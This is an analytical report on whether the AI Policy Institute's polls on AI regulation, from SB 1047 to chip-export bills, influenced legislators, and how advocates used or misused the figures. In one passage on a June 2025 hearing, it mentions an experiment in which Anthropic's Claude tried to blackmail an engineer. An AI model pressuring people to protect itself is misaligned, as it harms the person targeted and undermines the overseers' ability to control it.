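Each overall result is a weighted average of the results for tech workers and everyone else, so the share of tech workers in the sample can be estimated from the three figures. On the Frontier Model Division, for example, 71% of tech workers, 51% of others and 53% of the whole sample were in favour, which implies that about one respondent in ten worked in tech. The same calculation for the other questions, allowing for rounding, gives a range of 8% to 14%, or roughly 80 to 140 of the 1,000 respondents after weighting. If weighting reduced precision as much for this group as for the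 full sample, the group's margin of error was between ±14 and ±18 points.

A clear majority of tech workers may well have supported the bill, but the poll can't show that they supported it more than other Californians, 58% of whom were in favour. On some questions they were less supportive. AIPI found that 60% of tech workers supported mandatory tests for catastrophic capabilities and 23% opposed them, compared with 68% and 9% of everyone else. The two groups answered almost identically when asked how their representatives should vote, with 46% and 47% in favour.

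The release also seems to have mixed up some rows. It gave overall support for mandatory testing as 73%, but the crosstabs show 67% for testing and 73% for emergency shutdown. It put tech workers' support for liability at 60%, when it was 73%. It described support as "even higher" among independents, at 51%, when the overall figure was 59%. It left out Republicans, who supported the bill by 44% to 33%.

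### Who used the numbers

In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support SB 1047, and that polls had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support". The office named no pollster, but the claim about tech workers probably came from AIPI's July survey, which doesn't support the comparison. The office repeated both sentences a month later in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

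The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published AIPI's July results on its site. In the institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), its director, Anthony Aguirre, argued that the results confirmed "how little impact" the campaign against the bill had had. But there was no earlier poll to compare them with, so they can't confirm that the campaign had little effect.

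AIPI used its early August poll to argue over the bill's text. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, the company wanted to drop the Frontier Model Division and remove most penalties for violations that hadn't yet led to harm or an imminent risk. AIPI asked voters about such proposals and reported the answers in *Poll*, a release that names Anthropic in its headline. Voters preferred keeping the division by 56% to 16% and enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred by 69% to 17%. Colson claimed an "undeniable public mandate" for the stronger version of the bill and accused Anthropic of trying to "water it down".

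Ten days after AIPI finished interviewing, an Assembly committee made the changes anyway, passing the bill without the division and with narrower enforcement, much as Anthropic had asked. AIPI's next poll found 70% support for the weakened bill, but its main question described the bill in the same words as in July, so the answers couldn't reflect the changes. Voters were probably responding to the general idea of safety tests and liability, so their support is weak evidence that they wanted particular provisions.

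The Chamber released its poll just before the Assembly's vote in late August, and Politico's California newsletter reported it along with AIPI's contrary findings. The Chamber initially held back the full results. Once the poll's question was public, Wiener told The American Prospect that it was a "manipulative push poll question" that "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no ties to the bill also called it "really badly biased" and thought AIPI's was "a much fairer question".

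Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, called the Chamber's poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". Three weeks later Olle promoted the YouGov poll, whose description of the bill was more accurate than the Chamber's but just as one-sided. The co-sponsors were still being selective on the day of the veto. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, counted "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition behind the bill. They took that figure from the May poll, which had described an earlier version of the bill and given no case against it, when they could have used the 62% from two weeks before the veto.

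### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, while David Binder Research was still interviewing voters for the first of these polls. In late August the Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The Senate approved it again by 29 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown over a summer in which every published poll except the Chamber's had favoured the bill. The industry had lobbied hard then, and the polls may have kept some legislators from turning against the bill, but there is no sign in the tallies that they won any over.

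Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public "a false sense of security". The message doesn't mention voters, public support or any polls, including the Chamber's, and it rejects the view that California should leave the matter to Congress. A veto message is a public justification, so Newsom may still have looked at the polls in private.

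AIPI had tried to make a veto look politically risky, announcing in August that voters would blame Newsom if an AI-enabled catastrophe followed. Its July survey suggested a smaller risk. When AIPI asked how voters would react if their state representative supported SB 1047, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person and 16% less likely, but the largest group, 47%, said it wouldn't make a difference.

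## Who in Congress and the states has used the polls, and can an effect be measured?

State legislators and advocacy groups have cited AIPI's polls by name, but members of Congress seem to do so rarely, if at all. A handful of web searches for AIPI in senators' press releases, hearing records, members' letters and opinion articles found no member of Congress who named it as a source. The searches could have missed some citations because they didn't cover state bill analyses or the sponsors' pages for three federal proposals from late 2026 (the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts). Politicians also cite polls without naming the pollster, as State Senator Wiener's office did over SB 1047.

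### Who has cited AIPI

The clearest use of the polls by elected officials came in 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Eight legislators from seven states wrote a joint letter against the ban with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. In the letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues cited AIPI for the claim that 82% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI.

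That figure is probably a mistake. In AIPI's launch poll, 56% supported such an agency, and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Gonzalez and colleagues ended by urging "the 82% of Americans who think AI needs oversight" to contact Congress. Even the correct figure would have been an odd choice, because support for a federal agency does not imply support for state laws. When AIPI asked about state regulation more directly in June 2026, only 16% of voters favored barring states from regulating AI, while 50% favored letting them act until Congress did and 20% favored letting them set their own rules indefinitely.

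The consumer group Public Citizen has used AIPI's polls more heavily. In late 2025, Republicans in Congress were trying to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* warned lawmakers who sided with the industry that they were "on the wrong side of public opinion". Five of its 17 entries are AIPI polls, more than from any other pollster. An April 2026 memo (Public Citizen, 2026) still included AIPI's July 2024 finding on competition with China.

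The nearest thing to a citation of the polls in Congress came from AIPI's own side. Mark Beall of AIPN testified in June 2025 at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, recorded in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). When Representative LaHood asked about the proposed ban on state laws, Beall worried that thousands of state bills would slow American companies down, but also saw "clear evidence in the polling" that the public wanted federal guardrails. Beall preferred federal rules that would override state ones. Beall didn't name a pollster, and no member of the committee mentioned a poll.

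Senator Bernie Sanders cited a poll that wasn't AIPI's when he called on Congress to regulate AI. According to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* (2026), he relied on the finding that 97% of Americans want AI safety to be subject to rules, which Public Citizen's list attributes to Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project. *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), from the campaign group Demand Progress, also made its case without AIPI, using the group's own poll by the Bullfinch Group and results from Gallup, Pew and the Institute for Family Studies.

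AIPI appears on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, but as a lobbying ally. AIPI and Amazon both signed a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council supporting the federal AI Safety Institute.

### Polls on bills before Congress

AIPI polled 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts in January 2026 and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races in February. In both groups, 81% chose regulatory guardrails over no regulation. The same comparison also produced the highest support for oversight in AIPI's June survey.

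The AI Policy Institute gave margins of error of ±2.4 points for the districts and ±2.1 for the states, but these apply to the combined samples. The House poll averaged only 283 people per district. If precision was about the same in every district, the margin for a single district would be roughly ±7.6 points (2.4 × √10). That is too small to cast doubt on a lead of 81% to 8%, but large enough to obscure smaller differences between districts. The release gives only combined results.

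This release quotes Beall rather than Colson. Beall, who is given an AIPN job title, refers to "our polling" and says the results are "why we need AI legislation now". The release calls AIPN the "sister advocacy organization" of AIPI. The polling charity and the lobbying group were acting as a single organization, at least in publicity.

AIPI turned to specific legislation in June 2026, with a one-day survey of 1,023 likely voters and a margin of error of ±3.9 points. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reported these results:

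| Bill | Main aim | Support | Oppose | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | More congressional oversight of exports of advanced AI chips | 66% | 13% | 72% | 63% |
| MATCH Act | Get allies to match US limits on chipmaking equipment for China | 63% | 14% | 77% | 59% |
| Chip Security Act | Make exporters add security checks and report diverted chips | 60% | 15% | 68% | 57% |

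On each of the three bills, 21% to 25% of voters took neither side, which isn't surprising for export-control law. Republicans favored each bill more than Democrats did, which is useful to anyone trying to persuade a Republican Congress.

AIPN had been promoting one of these bills, the Chip Security Act, for at least a year. At the June 2025 hearing, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, who had introduced the act, asked Beall how important it was to stop chip smuggling. Beall replied that measures like the act were "absolutely instrumental". AIPI's poll gave the bill's supporters a number to quote, but it couldn't have inspired the bill, which already existed.

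The order was similar with Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft federal framework for AI. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), a release from her office in April 2026, listed AIPN among the draft's supporters. It quoted Colson, as AIPN's director, praising her plan to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation permanent. The release included praise from more than twenty people and groups but cited no polls. Two months later, AIPI reported that 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported authorising the center.

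AIPN has clearly gained access to Congress. Beall was also on the panel at a House Oversight subcommittee's discussion of AI in April 2026, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Dave Min's office. The article reports that Beall warned about national security and the country's competitive edge, but it doesn't mention polling. His background as a former Pentagon official may help more with access than survey results do.

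### Testing the "permission structure" claim

Slingshot Strategies claims that AIPI's polls, spread by the press, created a permission structure for AI regulation, meaning that they reassured politicians they could safely take a position they would otherwise avoid. This is plausible, since a politician with no settled view on AI might well be relieved to learn that voters of both parties favour rules. But the firm names no lawmaker who changed position, and no bill or vote that the polls affected, in its case study.

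Good evidence of an effect would be a legislator or aide explaining that a poll had changed a decision, or a group of offices changing position after AIPI briefed them while similar offices did not. An experiment would be better. In 2008, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a budget proposal and gave a randomly chosen half of legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. So polls can influence votes, at least when they are local and about the proposal being voted on. AIPI could have run a similar experiment in the ten House districts it polled, but most of its polls are national, and they often ask about AI regulation in general.

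The June 2025 hearing gives some idea of where members found their arguments. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the danger of uncontrolled AI with a clip from *The Matrix* and a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker, then announced plans for an AGI Safety Act. Representative Dunn was disturbed by an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Representative Johnson asked whether safety would slow America down, much the same trade-off that AIPI had been asking voters about since 2023. Jack Clark of Anthropic answered that airbags and seat belts had helped the car market grow.

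Members had clearly taken up the safety framing, and they attributed it to AI companies, researchers and films. A single hearing about China can't settle whether the polls had an effect, and a poll that reassured someone in private wouldn't show up in a transcript. Earlier hearings also provide evidence of industry influence. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed a Senate Judiciary subcommittee's AI hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry and worked to shape how people understood AI's past and future.

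The claim that voters wanted regulation also predated AIPI, which launched in August 2023. In May 2023, on the day OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to the Senate, The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) publicised a Change Research survey in which twice as many voters preferred regulation by Congress as preferred leaving AI to technology companies. Only 15% thought regulation would stifle innovation.

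### Other polls in the same fights

The Senate's vote on the ten-year ban was the biggest congressional decision on AI regulation in 2025, and the poll made for it came from another group, Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. The group had already organised 77 groups against the ban. The House passed the budget bill containing the ban on 22 May. A week later, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) presented a survey of 1,022 voters by the firm Echelon Insights. It found that 59% of voters opposed the ban. Among Republicans, 50% opposed it and 31% supported it. The ban made 52% of voters less likely to support the whole budget bill.

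The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1, a result that a letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) cited that November to argue against reviving it. With a vote that lopsided, the polls' influence can't be separated from other influences. Blackburn, whose opposition sank the proposal, told the Senate that states had to be able to protect "Tennessee creators and precious children" until Congress acted, as Politico later reported. Those concerns were closer to Common Sense Media's themes than to AIPI's concern with catastrophe, and Tennessee already had AI laws to defend. Political scientists who had run their own poll that April left the cause open, writing in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that lawmakers were in line with public opinion, "whatever motivated" them.

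In New York, supporters of the RAISE Act, a state bill on the most advanced AI models, also had polling from a firm other than the AI Policy Institute. Shelter (2025), of Beacon Research, reported in *NEW POLL* that 84% of 1,002 registered voters supported the bill and 8% opposed it. The firm also found that 64% would be more likely to vote for a candidate who backed the bill and 4% would be less likely. The article was sponsored content and directly promised legislators that voters would reward them.

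The 84% total seems inconsistent with the subgroup figures. Support was 97% among Black voters, 90% among white voters and 79% among Hispanic voters, which should put the total nearer 90% unless support was much lower in other groups. The bill became law, but many bills pass without a poll behind them, so its passage doesn't show that the poll had an effect.

By 2026, lawmakers had plenty of polls on AI to consult besides AIPI's. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) used a nationally representative sample. Fox News (2026) drew its respondents at random from a national voter file, which avoids the main weakness of AIPI's opt-in panels. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came from a progressive polling project. The table compares their results with AIPI's finding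 on mandatory safety tests before release.

| Poll, 2026 | View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| Fox News, May | Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 80% | 83% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Support mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
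| Navigator Research, October | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 61% |

The overall majorities support AIPI's central claim that most voters want more regulation. They also make AIPI's influence harder to detect, because a lawmaker who had never heard of the group could have learned the same thing from Fox News. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland centre CISSM, reports majority support in both parties for five proposals before Congress, even though respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation.

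AIPI's claim that partisan differences are "negligible" has less support. The gap between the parties was 24 points in Annenberg's survey and 13 in Navigator's. Some of that gap may come from asking people to judge the current government, which Republicans are less inclined to fault under a Republican president. But the parties also split in a Fox News poll that made voters choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose acting independently. AIPI had found 55% support for working with other countries among Democrats and 49% among Republicans. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026) also describes growing partisan divides on AI governance after a more cooperative start.

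In Politico's own poll in May 2026, only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. But when told that safety rules might let China develop faster, Trump voters who identified with the MAGA movement split 42% to 42% between safety and speed. Among other Trump voters, 54% still put safety first. In AIPI's 2024 poll, which hadn't mentioned that possibility, 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach.

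Dean Ball, who had helped AIPI word its last SB 1047 poll and had since been lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, commented on Politico's results. He thought Republican voters weren't "buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome", but that they didn't want to shut AI down either. AIPI's June survey had similar findings. Ball is a rare example of someone who worked on an AIPI poll and later wrote federal policy, although nothing suggests that the poll affected the plan.

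### How much AI weighs with voters

AIPI's theory of influence depends on politicians fearing they will lose votes over AI, which AIPI itself admitted mattered less to voters than other issues. The AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, from January 2024, reported that 76% of voters would prefer a candidate who supported regulating AI and 24% would prefer one who favoured a hands-off policy. Voters apparently couldn't choose "not sure", and they knew nothing else about the candidates. In a real election they would also know each candidate's party and views on prices, healthcare and immigration.

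AIPI also showed those voters unattributed quotations about AI from several politicians, and Senator Ted Cruz's dismissive remarks got the worst response. Texas re-elected Cruz that November, and the following year he led the push for the ten-year ban on state AI laws, so the poll doesn't seem to have worried him.

More Americans have come to see AI as a priority since then. In December 2025, only 7% put it among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to address. Navigator Research found 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, level with crime and taxes but far below inflation at 61%. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor that a September poll of 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues, although half of those voters thought AI was moving too fast.

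A new organisation founded by Alex Bores had commissioned that September poll. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, then ran for Congress in 2026 and lost after becoming a leading target of the AI industry's political spending. His loss shows that Shelter's finding that most voters would reward supporters of the act doesn't guarantee a supporter will win, though one race in which the other side spent heavily can't disprove the finding.

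AI was an issue in the campaign for the November 2026 midterms. In May, Politico reported that pro-innovation and pro-regulation groups were spending millions of dollars to back candidates. By September, according to Common Dreams, opposition to nearby data centres was dominating the election season. That is a more local worry than the catastrophic risk AIPI had set out to draw attention to.

Some candidates did talk about catastrophe. William Lawrence won the Democratic nomination in Michigan's 7th district, one of the ten that AIPI had polled in January, partly by campaigning on fears about data centres. Common Dreams reported that in September Lawrence called for a pause on AI development because of the risk of bioweapons and rogue AI. As evidence, Lawrence cited public warnings from researchers at AI companies, one of whom had just resigned from Anthropic. A Data for Progress poll published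 that week found 68% support for a pause that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed in Congress.
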